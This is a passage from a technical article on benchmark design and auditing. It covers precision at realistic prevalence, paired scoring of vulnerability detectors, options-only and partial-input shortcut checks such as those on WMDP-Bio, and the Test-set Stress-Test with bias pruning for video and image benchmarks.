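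The competence floor is useful for detecting one-sided answers, but it is a poor measure of how well a model tells the classes apart. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0%, while a coin flip has one of 50%. Gemini 3 Flash's floor in phage identification is 42.7%, lower than a coin flip's, although the model clearly uses the sequence.

An accuracy of exactly 50% on a balanced test is also a warning sign, because a model that gives every item the same answer gets that score. GPT-4o-mini scored 50.00% in phage identification both when it reasoned step by step and when it answered directly. Random guessing would get exactly 600 of 1,200 items right only about 2% of the time, so GPT-4o-mini probably gave the same answer to nearly every item.

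### Precision at a realistic prevalence

A biologist who screens a sample wants to know how many of the flagged sequences are phages. This is the precision, and it depends on the prevalence π in the sample:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1 - \pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

On a test with equal numbers of phages and other sequences, Gemini 3 Flash flagged 938 sequences as phages and was right about 594, a precision of 63%. Precision would be lower if phages were rarer. In a sample of 1,000 phages and 9,000 other sequences, the model would flag 990 phages and 5,160 others at the same error rates, a precision of 16%. If only one sequence in a hundred were a phage, precision would fall to 1.7%.

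The table compares Gemini 3 Flash with two invented systems that have the same accuracy on PhageBench.

| System | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | F1 | Precision at 50% | Precision at 10% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% | 57.3% | 70.8% | 0.77 | 63% | 16% | 1.7% |
| Even-handed system | 70.8% | 29.2% | 70.8% | 0.71 | 71% | 21% | 2.4% |
| Cautious system | 42.7% | 1.0% | 70.8% | 0.59 | 98% | 83% | 30% |

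Accuracy doesn't distinguish these systems, and F1 ranks them in the opposite order from precision. The cautious system would suit a biologist who wants a short list for expensive laboratory work, though it would miss more than half of the phages. Gemini 3 Flash would be more useful as a first filter because, in the sample with 1,000 phages, it would discard 3,850 sequences and lose only ten phages.

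The true positive rate divided by the false positive rate is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that a sequence is a phage. For Gemini 3 Flash, that factor is only 1.7. If one sequence in a hundred is a phage, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to about 1.7:99.

Phage prevalence varies with how biologists prepare the sample. In *Targeted viromes and total metagenomes capture distinct components of bee gut phage communities*, Sbardellati and Vannette (2024) sequenced DNA from honey bee guts. When they sequenced all the DNA, software identified about 4% of the longer assembled fragments as phages. When they first filtered out most of the bacteria, the share was about 66%. With the rates above, Gemini 3 Flash's precision would be about 7% on the unfiltered samples and 77% on the filtered ones.

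Counting the flags would also give a misleading estimate of how common phages are. The expected share of flagged sequences is

$$f = \text{FPR} + \pi\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

so Gemini 3 Flash would flag about 59% of the fragments in the unfiltered samples, where phages make up only 4%.

Low precision at low prevalence also occurs outside phage research. *Euston* (2026) presents a model trained to resist false mathematical claims. By its estimate, if one statement in a hundred were false, about 98.5% of the statements that the model flagged as false would in fact be true. The paper describes its balanced benchmark as appropriate for measuring how well the model separates true statements from false ones, but not for representing deployment conditions.

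The same problem affects much better detectors. Baygin and colleagues calculate that a system with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% has a precision of 89% when the classes are the same size, but only 0.8% when one item in a thousand is positive. Its balanced accuracy is 85% in both cases.

### Whether the rates carry over

These calculations assume that both rates stay the same outside the benchmark. PhageBench's identification task uses complete phage genomes, but phages in real samples are mostly fragments, so the true positive rate may be lower there. The false positive rate depends on the other DNA in the sample. In a sample where one sequence in ten is a phage, Gemini 3 Flash's precision would be 26% if the rest were all protozoa and 11% if they were all plasmids.

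Hegarty, Riddell and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking informatics approaches for virus discovery*, built artificial samples with proportions like those in environmental data. About 68% of the sequences were bacterial, 10% viral and 5% from plasmids. Bacteria therefore made up about three quarters of the negatives, compared with one sixth in PhageBench. In samples like theirs, a model's precision would depend largely on its error rate on bacterial fragments.

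Hegarty and colleagues scored combinations of virus-finding programs with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the true and predicted labels. The best combination reached 0.77 on these samples. When they used equal numbers of viral and nonviral sequences, the best score rose to 0.91.

The change in class balance alone could account for most of that difference. A program that classified 95.5% of each class correctly would have an MCC of 0.91 with equal classes and about 0.80 at a prevalence of 10%. The remaining gap is small enough that a different mix of sequences, or a different trade-off between accuracy on the two classes, could explain it.

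### When the realistic negatives are harder

Changing the negative examples had a larger effect in a study of software security. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested programs that predict whether a commit, a recorded change to software, introduces a vulnerability. Earlier tests included only commits that introduced or fixed vulnerabilities. Nguyen and colleagues added the ordinary commits that do neither, which make up most of a programmer's work.

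For Linux, the narrow test had 922 commits that introduced vulnerabilities and 1,691 that fixed them. The realistic test had the same 922 among 157,961 commits, or 0.6%. The table shows average results for seven programs trained on the narrow kind of data. PR-AUC summarises precision across all levels of recall, and a random ranking scores about the share of commits that introduced vulnerabilities.

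| Measure | Narrow test | Random ranking, narrow test | Realistic test | Random ranking, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-AUC | 0.805 | 0.35 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| AUROC | 0.853 | 0.50 | 0.681 | 0.50 |

Much of the steep fall in PR-AUC comes from the lower prevalence. Even on the realistic test, the programs scored almost three times as high as a random ranking.

The fall in AUROC is more informative, because prevalence alone can't cause it. Baygin and colleagues show this by copying every negative item in a balanced test 99 times. AUROC stayed at 0.866, while a measure similar to PR-AUC fell from 0.884 to 0.354. The ordinary commits in the Linux test must therefore have been harder for the programs to tell from the vulnerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to class imbalance, but their AUROC results suggest that the change in negatives also mattered. Even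 after training on realistic data, the average AUROC on Linux was only 0.641.

F1 scores from balanced and realistic tests can't be compared directly either. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) includes a skewed test of 1,019 vulnerable and 5,032 harmless functions. The best model's F1 on this test was 0.46, well above the 0.29 that flagging every function would score. On a balanced test, an F1 of 0.46 would be worse than flagging every function, which would score 0.67.

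### Scoring pairs

Paired scoring shows whether a system responds to the feature that determines the label. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 68 models on their pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, in which the repaired version is usually longer. They ran seven of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, on six sets of pairs, and the other 61, all smaller open models, on one set. Each model classified every function separately three times, and they scored the majority answer.

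A pair has four possible outcomes. Cichoń and Dmitruk compare them with a null model that flags each function with a fixed probability p, whatever the code contains.

| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Repaired version | Probability under the null model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Flagged | Cleared | p(1 − p) |
| Both flagged | Flagged | Flagged | p² |
| Both cleared | Cleared | Cleared | (1 − p)² |
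| Reversed | Cleared | Flagged | p(1 − p) |

The null model's recall is p, and its precision is one half because half of the functions are vulnerable. Its F1 is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times p}{\tfrac{1}{2} + p} = \frac{2p}{1 + 2p}$$

A system with no skill can raise its F1 on a balanced test just by flagging more items. If it flags each item at random with probability p, its F1 rises from 0.50 when p is 0.5 to 0.64 when p is 0.9 and 0.67 when p is 1. Over the same range, the share of pairs in which it labels both items correctly falls from 25% to 9% to 0%.

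The net score is the share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed pairs. It is zero for the null model at every p, since correct and reversed pairs are equally common. These are the results for five of the models on the largest set, which has 1,000 pairs.

| Model | Flag rate | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 68% | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7% | 0.667 |
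| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8% | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5% | 0.590 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 48% | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8% | 0.524 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1, but it flagged both functions in more than four fifths of the pairs. Across the 42 combinations of seven models and six sets, F1 had a rank correlation of +0.86 with the share of pairs with both functions flagged. F1's correlation with the share of correct pairs was only +0.16, with an interval that includes zero.

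The share of correct pairs can also be misleading. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gets more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8, but it also reverses far more pairs, which suggests that more of its correct pairs are luck. A coin flip would get 25% of pairs right, a higher share than 65 of the 68 models achieved, because it gives the two versions different verdicts half the time. It would also reverse 25% of pairs, so its net score would be zero.

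For 37 of the 68 models, the 95% interval for the net score includes zero. Those models may still have some skill, since 1,000 pairs may be too few to detect a small effect. Of the other models, 30 have a net score above zero and one has a net score below.

Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that scores calculated function by function measure the flag rate more than the model. Their evidence supports this for F1 but not for accuracy. When every function gets a verdict, the net score equals TPR minus FPR, so

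$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{Net score}}{2}$$

Accuracy on the separate functions therefore ranks models in the same order as the net score, and the null model scores 50% whatever share of the functions it flags.

The pairs also provide evidence of what the verdicts are based on. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged both versions in 53% of pairs and cleared both in 27%, whereas a null model flagging at random at the same rate would do so in 40% and 14%. Claude evidently responds to something in the code, but often to something that the repair leaves unchanged. For 64 of the 68 models, the two verdicts in a pair agreed more often than independent verdicts would. In an unpaired test, a model could earn points by responding to features that a repair doesn't change, such as a function's purpose, if those features were more common in vulnerable functions.

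PhageBench's contamination task could also use pairs of equally long inputs, both with DNA from the same phage but only one with host DNA. A model that relied only on the type of phage would give both inputs the same answer.

### Figures to report

A report on a balanced test should give the number of items in each class and both error rates, with a separate rate for each kind of negative. For Gemini 3 Flash in phage identification, the report would give the main figures below. Their 95% intervals use the Wilson method, which Baygin and colleagues describe and which works well for rates near 0% or 100%.

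| Figure | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (600 phages) | 99.0% | 97.8–99.5% |
| False positive rate (600 other sequences) | 57.3% | 53.3–61.2% |
| False positive rate, plasmids (100) | 90% | 83–94% |
| False positive rate, protozoa (100) | 31% | 23–41% |
| Flag rate | 78.2% | Depends on the mix of items |
| Precision if 4% of sequences are phages | About 7% | Depends on the rates carrying over |

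Any precision estimate needs a stated prevalence. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), which tests systems that look for power-line defects, makes this point about its own data. Defects appear in 37.9% of its items because of how the designers built the set, while reported rates on real lines are 10 to 100 times lower.

The report should also include the number of answers the grading program couldn't read, because these can be mistaken for a lack of skill. One model in the security tests, Ministral-3-8B, put its verdict in bold type, and the program missed the verdict on 14% of functions. Accepting the bold type raised its share of correct pairs from 8.3% to 11.4%. A tight limit on output length can have a similar effect. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, GPT-5.2 gave no verdict in 19% of its responses.

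For paired tests, Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend reporting all four outcomes, the net score and the null model's results. They would rank one model above another only if the interval for the difference between them, calculated on the same pairs, excludes zero. In their rankings by correct pairs, only 3 of 36 comparisons between neighbouring models met this standard.

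## Auditing the finished test set for remaining shortcuts

Balanced sampling removes only the cues that designers thought of. They audit the finished test for others by checking how much of it a system can answer without the intended capability. Applying a fixed rule to the answer options takes the fewest resources. Partial-input tests take more because they need capable models, and training a classifier on part of the test set takes the most.

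### Fixed rules for choosing an option

Question writers often make the right answer the longest because it needs qualifications that wrong answers don't. This happened in WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions that researchers use to estimate how much a model knows about potentially dangerous biology. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the questions, compared with 25% by chance. A small language model, gemma-2b-it, scored 44.0% with the full questions. Always choosing the longest option would score almost as well, so the model's score alone is weak evidence that it knows any biology, although it may have used knowledge rather than length.

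O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, put the share at 46%. The two groups may have measured length or handled ties differently.

Set phrases can be cues too. Farrell and colleagues found that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct in WMDP-Bio. Gemma-2b-it chose "All of the above" even when it was the first option.

Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, tried five rules on six benchmarks of questions about videos.

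| Rule | Option it chooses |
|---|---|
| Overlap | The one that shares the most words and word pairs with the question |
| Longest | The one with the most characters |
| Shortest | The one with the fewest characters |
| Odd | The one least similar to the other options |
| Cluster | The one most similar to the other options |

They measure the similarity of two options as

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

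where A and B are the sets of words and word pairs in each option. The cluster rule can work because writers often create wrong options by changing one detail of the right answer. Each wrong option then resembles the right answer more than it resembles the other wrong ones. If two options tie, the rule earns half a point when one of them is correct.

The best of the five rules beat chance by 2.9 to 9.7 points, depending on the benchmark. Picking the best rule after seeing the scores favours lucky results, especially on small tests. On Perception Test, which has 454 questions, the best rule beat chance by 4.1 points, which is within the margin of error for a single rule (about 4.3 points). The 9.7-point gap on EgoSchema, which has 500 questions, is far too large to be luck.

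When a fixed rule scores high, the designers know exactly which cue to repair, but they can't conclude that any language model uses it. A low score shows only that the particular rule they tried doesn't work as a shortcut.

### Keeping the options similar in length

In *EXACT*, Yi, Pan and colleagues (2025) control the length of answer options as they build their benchmark. ExAct has 3,521 questions about videos of skilled activities such as basketball, cooking and playing the piano. Each question has one correct expert comment and four wrong ones. Every wrong comment must be 80% to 120% as long as the right one, and their word counts may differ by at most eight.

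As with the repaired functions, a small difference in length is still a cue if it always goes the same way, so designers of five-option questions should also check that the right answer is the longest in about a fifth of them.

### Withholding the video or image

In a partial-input test, a capable model answers the questions without the evidence they are supposed to require. Piercy and colleagues gave Gemini 3.6 Flash the questions and options from the six video benchmarks but no video. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

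| Benchmark | Chance | Best fixed rule | No video | With video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 23.0 | 40.3 | 86.7 |
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 29.7 | 47.6 | 80.6 |
| LVBench | 25.0 | 29.2 | 40.4 | 84.1 |
| QBench-Video | 37.3 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 74.7 |
| Perception Test | 31.6 | 35.7 | 37.8 | 82.6 |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 68.2 |

The model did better than chance on all six benchmarks, and better than the best fixed rule. To compare benchmarks with different chance levels, Piercy and colleagues calculate how much of the model's advantage over chance remains without the video:

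$$R = \frac{\text{No video} - \text{Chance}}{\text{With video} - \text{Chance}}$$

R is 45% for EgoSchema, 12% for Perception Test and 29% on average. The models still need the video for most of their advantage, but a developer could raise a model's EgoSchema score considerably by improving only its guessing.

A model may score high without the video because it knows what usually happens in such scenes, picks up cues in the wording of the options, or saw the questions during training. Piercy and colleagues don't claim to know which of these explains their results. They did rule out a preference for certain answer letters by showing the model only the video, without the question or options, and having it name a letter. Its accuracy fell to about chance.

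Mistakes in the answer key don't explain the results either. For LVBench, 34 people answered the questions again from the videos, and Piercy and colleagues changed the key for 313 of the 1,530 answerable questions (20.5%). The corrected key raised Gemini's score by about one point, both with and without the video.

Answers that the grading program can't read can hide a cue, just as they hid skill in the security tests. Under QBench-Video's official grading rules, one run without video scored 17.3% because the program rejected 562 of 868 answers that had the letter in brackets. The same answers scored 50.8% with a more tolerant program.

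### Comparing the result with the right baseline

The majority-class baseline is also the reference point for partial-input scores. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only model scored 55.3% on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Always answering "No" scores 52.0%, so the wording of the questions gave the model only about three points over the baseline. The best model with access to the images scored 68.8%.

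Splitting the score by class can also explain why it is above chance. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) tests models on CT and MRI scans. Without the scan, MedGemma-4B almost always chose "no pathology seen", so it got nearly all the normal cases right and few of the abnormal ones. A model with this pattern has a cautious default answer but isn't using a cue that distinguishes the cases.

### Withholding the question

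For a knowledge test such as WMDP-Bio, the essential evidence is the question itself. O'Brien and colleagues needed such a check because they wanted to know whether a model lacks knowledge of dangerous biology when its training data contain little about it. A test that rewards good guessing would overstate the model's knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models only the four answer options for each question. Llama 3.3 70B chose the right one 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. All three were right on 405 questions (31.8%), compared with about 14% if their successes had been independent, so the models evidently tended to get the same questions right. The researchers removed these 405 questions and named the remaining 868-question set WMDP-Bio Robust.

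Based on the published figures, the three models' options-only scores on the remaining questions work out to 33.5%, 28.7% and 26.8%. These are much closer to the 25% chance level, but part of the drop is guaranteed because the method removes only questions that all three models answered correctly. A fairer check would use a fourth model that was not used to select the questions.

The table shows how O'Brien and colleagues' own models did on the full questions. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters, and the filters removed documents related to dangerous biology from its training data.

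| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 removed questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |

O'Brien and colleagues see the higher scores on the removed questions as confirmation that those questions contain exploitable patterns. But the questions probably also measure knowledge. The strong filter, which took biology out of the training data, lowered accuracy by 24 points on the removed questions but by less than nine on the others. If the removed questions measured only skill at guessing, the filter should have made little difference to them. However, the documents it took out might instead have taught the unfiltered model how correct answers in this field tend to sound.

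A model can answer without the question and still use relevant knowledge. If the four options are statements about leases and only one is true, a lawyer could pick it without seeing the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models sometimes infer the missing question from the options and solve it, and at other times rely on shallow cues. It concludes that options-only accuracy alone doesn't show that a dataset is flawed. Designers therefore have to read the flagged questions, and preferably the models' reasoning, before deciding what to remove.

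Withholding the question can reveal shortcuts that shuffling the options misses. Farrell and colleagues looked for questions that gemma-2b-it knew by requiring the right answer in all 24 possible orders of the options. The model managed this on 172 questions, but on 39 of them it also chose the right answer in all 24 orders when they left out the question. A model that is right in every order isn't just favoring a letter, but it could still be relying on a cue in the wording of the options.

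O'Brien and colleagues also prepared a version that never shows the options together. They calculated the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusted it for the answer's length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. The model can't compare the options, so it can't use one option's unusual length as a clue. They had to leave out 197 questions that make sense only with the options visible. On the other 1,076, the models trained on filtered data scored at about chance.

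### How strict to make a text-only filter

Yi and colleagues also remove questions that models can answer from the text alone. They give several language models the five comments without the video and drop the question if more than 20% of the models choose the right one. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, uses a majority vote of three models that aren't given the question, because a single model's results are noisier.

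Any such filter also removes some sound questions that the models guessed correctly. The table shows how often this would happen if the models guessed independently. Yi and colleagues' rule depends on the number of models, and the example assumes five.

| A question is removed if | Options | Sound questions lost |
|---|---|---|
| All three models are right (WMDP-Bio Robust) | 4 | 1.6% |
| At least two of three models are right (*BenchMarker*) | 4 | 15.6% |
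| More than 20% of five models are right (ExAct) | 5 | 26.3% |

A strict filter removes more of the questions that contain cues, but designers need more candidate questions to start with. Losing sound questions at random does little harm if enough remain. ExAct's filter seems well suited to a benchmark still being built, because its designers can write more questions, whereas WMDP-Bio's questions were already fixed.

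A text-only filter can't show whether a question can be answered from the video. Sixteen experts therefore reviewed the ExAct questions that passed the filter and removed those where the video didn't support the right answer or also supported a wrong one. In a separate test, experts scored 82.02% on the finished benchmark and non-experts scored 61.86%, so the filters left questions that people can answer by watching the videos.

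### Revealing the options after the search for evidence

Answer options can also influence how an agent gathers evidence. An agent that knows the five possible answers may search a long video only for those, although part of an expert's work is finding out what matters. Piercy and colleagues test this by letting an agent search without the options, saving a record of its steps, and revealing the options just before the final answer.

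The table gives results for Gaia, a proprietary video agent. In the last column, the agent answers in its own words without seeing the options, and another language model picks the option that best fits that answer.

| Benchmark | Options from the start | Options only at the end | Free answer matched to an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 85.5% | 85.5% | 78.4% |
| EgoSchema | 81.0% | 80.8% | 72.8% |
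| LVBench | 82.3% | 79.2% | 67.8% |
| QBench-Video | 68.3% | 65.6% | 60.8% |
| Perception Test | 80.6% | 78.9% | 73.6% |
| Video-MME v2 | 67.8% | 66.6% | 47.2% |

Piercy and colleagues ran three agents on the six benchmarks. In all 18 combinations, showing the options late gave a score within 3.4 points of the usual score. They conclude that the options mainly help agents choose an answer rather than guide their search. The options do have some effect on the search. When the researchers revealed them halfway through, the share of next steps in which agents searched for new clips rose from 4.0% to 10.1%.

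Withholding the options until the end keeps them from influencing the agent's search, but the agent can still choose the longest one. Grading free answers avoids this but makes the score depend on the grader. When two language models graded the same free answers, the resulting accuracies differed by up to 11.9 points.

### Classifiers trained on the benchmark

Models in a partial-input test can use only what they already know or can infer from one question at a time, while a classifier trained on some of the items can find patterns that run through the whole test as well. Researchers have used this method for years on tests in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Classifiers that saw only the second sentence predicted the answer with accuracy well above chance.

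Pacchiardi and colleagues applied the method to their nineteen benchmarks. They split each benchmark into three parts. They trained classifiers on the first part using thirteen sets of text features, chose the best classifier on the second, and scored it on the third. On nine benchmarks, kappa exceeded 0.2, which they treat as small but detectable agreement. It exceeded 0.6 on two of these, a legal test about corporate lobbying and a test of spatial reasoning. When two answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.6 corresponds to 80% accuracy.

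There was moderate statistical evidence that language models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tend to do better on the questions that these classifiers get right. For most of the other companies, the researchers had only two models, too few to detect a small effect. The models might also do better on these questions because the questions happen to be easier.

*MIRAGE* (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On the held-out test questions, this model outperformed every leading image-reading model in the comparison. A high ReXVQA score is therefore not good evidence that a model can read X-rays, but the result doesn't show that the other models ignored the images.

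Showing that a model uses a cue requires an experiment that changes only the cue, such as padding functions with comments. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports such an experiment on models that look for the mistake in a record of an agent's work. The researchers moved a cue elsewhere in the record but left the mistake in place.

### The Test-set Stress-Test

Many benchmarks have a test set but no training questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes training on the test questions before release. Its Test-set Stress-Test works as follows for a benchmark with images or videos.

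1. Divide the questions at random into k groups, called folds. Brown and colleagues use five.
2. Fine-tune a language model on the text, options and correct answers of four folds, without the images or videos.
3. Have this model answer the questions in the remaining fold, again from the text alone.
4. Repeat until every fold has been the remaining one once, starting from the original model each time.

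Every question then has a score from a model that never trained on it. Brown and colleagues call this the bias score, s(x). For a multiple-choice question, it is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For a question with a numerical answer, it measures how close the model's estimate is. The average over all N questions is the benchmark's score:

$$\text{TsT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} s(x)$$

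The model is Qwen2-7B, a small language model by current standards. The whole procedure for a benchmark of 5,130 questions takes about 36 minutes on one GPU.

### Separating test-set patterns from prior knowledge

A high bias score doesn't show where the answer came from. The model might have known before the fine-tuning how tall a refrigerator usually is. Brown and colleagues therefore also give every question to the original, untrained Qwen2-7B, which produces the zero-shot score s_ZS(x). The difference is the gain from training on the other folds:

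$$\Delta s(x) = s(x) - s_{\text{ZS}}(x)$$

If the untrained and trained models both give the right answer to a question a probability of 0.80, the question can be answered without the image, but the model learned nothing about it from the test set. If the probability for another question rises from 0.25 to 0.70 after training, the model has probably learned a pattern from the other test questions.

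The table shows the average scores for five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on the other folds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench asks about sizes, distances and directions in videos of rooms, and CV-Bench asks similar questions about images. Their designers generated the questions from templates, which left patterns in the answers. In VSI-Bench, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is never the right answer in the 42 questions that mention one.

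MMMU tests specialist knowledge and doesn't use templates. Training hardly changed the model's score, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that on MMMU, success without the image comes mostly from knowledge, while on VSI-Bench it comes to a large extent from patterns in the test. However, the near-zero gain on MMMU depends on the scoring method. When scoring counts only whether the model's top choice is right, training adds 5.4 points. This is about the same as the gain on MMStar, whose designers had already removed questions that language models could answer without the image.

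The test can reveal shortcuts that an ordinary partial-input test misses. The untrained model scored almost the same on MMStar (24.2) as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5). Training raised the MMStar score by 5.4 points and the VSI-Bench score by 13.6.

The separation isn't perfect, because training also teaches the model how to format its answers. On CV-Bench, many of the untrained model's answers began with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues scored these as random guesses. Counting them as wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 to 18.4 points. Training may also prompt a model to use facts it learned earlier, such as the usual size of a dishwasher. A large gain is therefore good evidence of learnable patterns, but some of it may have other causes.

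A small gain is only a lower limit, since a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed. The test also can't detect cues in the input it withholds. If every photograph with the answer "yes" were brighter than the others, a text-only model could not detect it.

### Finding out which pattern the model learned

Brown and colleagues also train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on hand-defined features, because a fine-tuned language model's score doesn't show which cue it used. The random forest runs in seconds on an ordinary processor and shows which features matter most. On VSI-Bench's object-size questions, it scored 61.4, compared with 29.9 for a baseline that uses only how common each answer is. Nearly all of its success came from the average size of each type of object. Dishwashers in the test, for example, average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation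 of 3.4 cm, so a model can estimate a dishwasher's size without the video. The designers could drop such questions or look for objects of more varied size.

Hand-made features can leak the answer. A feature can legitimately use the average size of dishwashers calculated from the training folds, but one that looks up how common the held-out question's own answer is would leak that answer. Brown and colleagues suggest shuffling the answers in the held-out fold and checking that none of that fold's features change.

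Related questions can also end up in different folds, so a classifier can learn about a room from some questions and use this to answer others about the same room. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a room in the same fold, the random forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0 to 38.8. The language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

Patterns in a test set can help a model even if its developers never train on that set, because they may train on other questions from the same templates. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 such questions about other rooms. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the apparent progress didn't depend on the video.

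### Removing the most predictable questions

Brown and colleagues give an algorithm, Iterative Bias Pruning, for removing the flagged questions. The designers set a maximum number of removals B, a batch size b and a threshold τ.

1. Calculate the bias score of every question still in the test.
2. Stop if no score is above τ.
3. Remove the b questions with the highest scores, or fewer if that would exceed B.
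4. Return to step 1 unless B questions are gone.

They recalculate the scores after each batch because removing questions changes the patterns in the rest. If half of the counting answers are "2" and the designers remove most of those questions, "3" may become the new best guess. This cycle of scoring and removal comes from AFLite, a 2020 filtering algorithm that trains classifiers on parts of a dataset, drops the held-out items they predict most reliably, and repeats. AFLite's classifiers usually use the whole input, while Brown and colleagues' classifiers use only the text.

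Brown and colleagues made the version of VSI-Bench they released, VSI-Bench-Debiased, with hand-written filters for each type of question instead of this algorithm. The filters used statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its type. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. The score of the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it.

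Removing questions that are easy to guess should lower the score without the video. The gap between the scores with and without the video is more informative, especially when compared with the gap after removing questions at random.

| Method | Questions removed | Gap between scores with and without video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.4 |
| Random removal | 54% | 12.4 on average |
| Algorithm, same share of every question type | 54% | 14.1 |
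| Algorithm, same number of each type as the hand-written filters | 54% | 14.5 and 14.7 (two runs) |
| Hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 |

Removing questions at random left the gap unchanged, so it matters which questions are removed, not just how many. The benefit also depends on the model. The hand-written filters widened the gap by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, a video model that scores high without seeing the video, but changed it by less than a point for four of the seven models tested. On MMMU, where the Stress-Test had detected few learnable patterns, removing the 100 questions with the largest gains had about the same effect as removing 100 at random.

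Pruning also changed what VSI-Bench measures. Among the relative-direction questions, the filters removed 324 of 378 medium ones and 257 of 373 hard ones, but only 5 of 217 easy ones. Easy questions therefore rose from 22% to 55% of this group. Brown and colleagues advise against treating the pruned version as a direct replacement for the original. The changed mix can't account for all of the wider gap, because the gap also widened when the algorithm removed the same share of every question type.

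Different methods also flag different questions. In one comparison, the language model selected 200 questions for removal and the random forest selected 1,000. Only 68 were on both lists, compared with about 39 expected by chance, so designers shouldn't treat any one list as the set of flawed questions. Brown and colleagues let the designer decide whether to rewrite a flagged question, vary the answers or accept the bias. They didn't repeat the Stress-Test on VSI-Bench-Debiased, so new patterns may have appeared. They recommend repeating the test before any further release.

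### What an audit of PhageBench would need

PhageBench needs a different kind of partial-input test. In four of its five tasks, every item has the same question and the same options, apart from their order. Without the sequence, a model could not tell the items apart, so it would score close to chance whatever cues the sequences contain. Withholding the whole sequence would be useful only for host prediction, where the options vary and a model might favour the most common hosts.

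For the other tasks, the designers could shuffle each sequence's bases at random, which would preserve its length and its share of G and C but destroy its genes. If a model identified phages equally well from shuffled sequences, it couldn't be relying on phage genes. If its accuracy fell to chance, it would need more than length and base composition, but it might still be using the frequency of short strings of bases rather than whole genes.

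The designers could test for that cue by training a simple classifier on each sequence's length and its counts of the 256 possible four-base strings, using four folds at a time. They would need to keep sequences from the same or closely related phages in one fold, because otherwise the classifier could recognise a familiar genome. If it identified phages with about 71% accuracy, it would match Gemini 3 Flash, the best model in the published results. That score would then be no evidence that a model can find phage genes, although Gemini 3 Flash might still have used them.

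## What balancing cannot guarantee

An audit can show that a classifier predicts the labels from base composition (how often each base or short string of bases occurs in a sequence), but not whether the designers should remove that cue. Researchers disagree about how far balancing should go, and the answer depends partly on which cues experts use.

### The case for removing every simple cue

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, hold that in a test of language understanding, no single feature should predict the label by itself. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. With two labels, the condition is

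$$P(y = 1 \mid x_i) = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every feature } x_i$$

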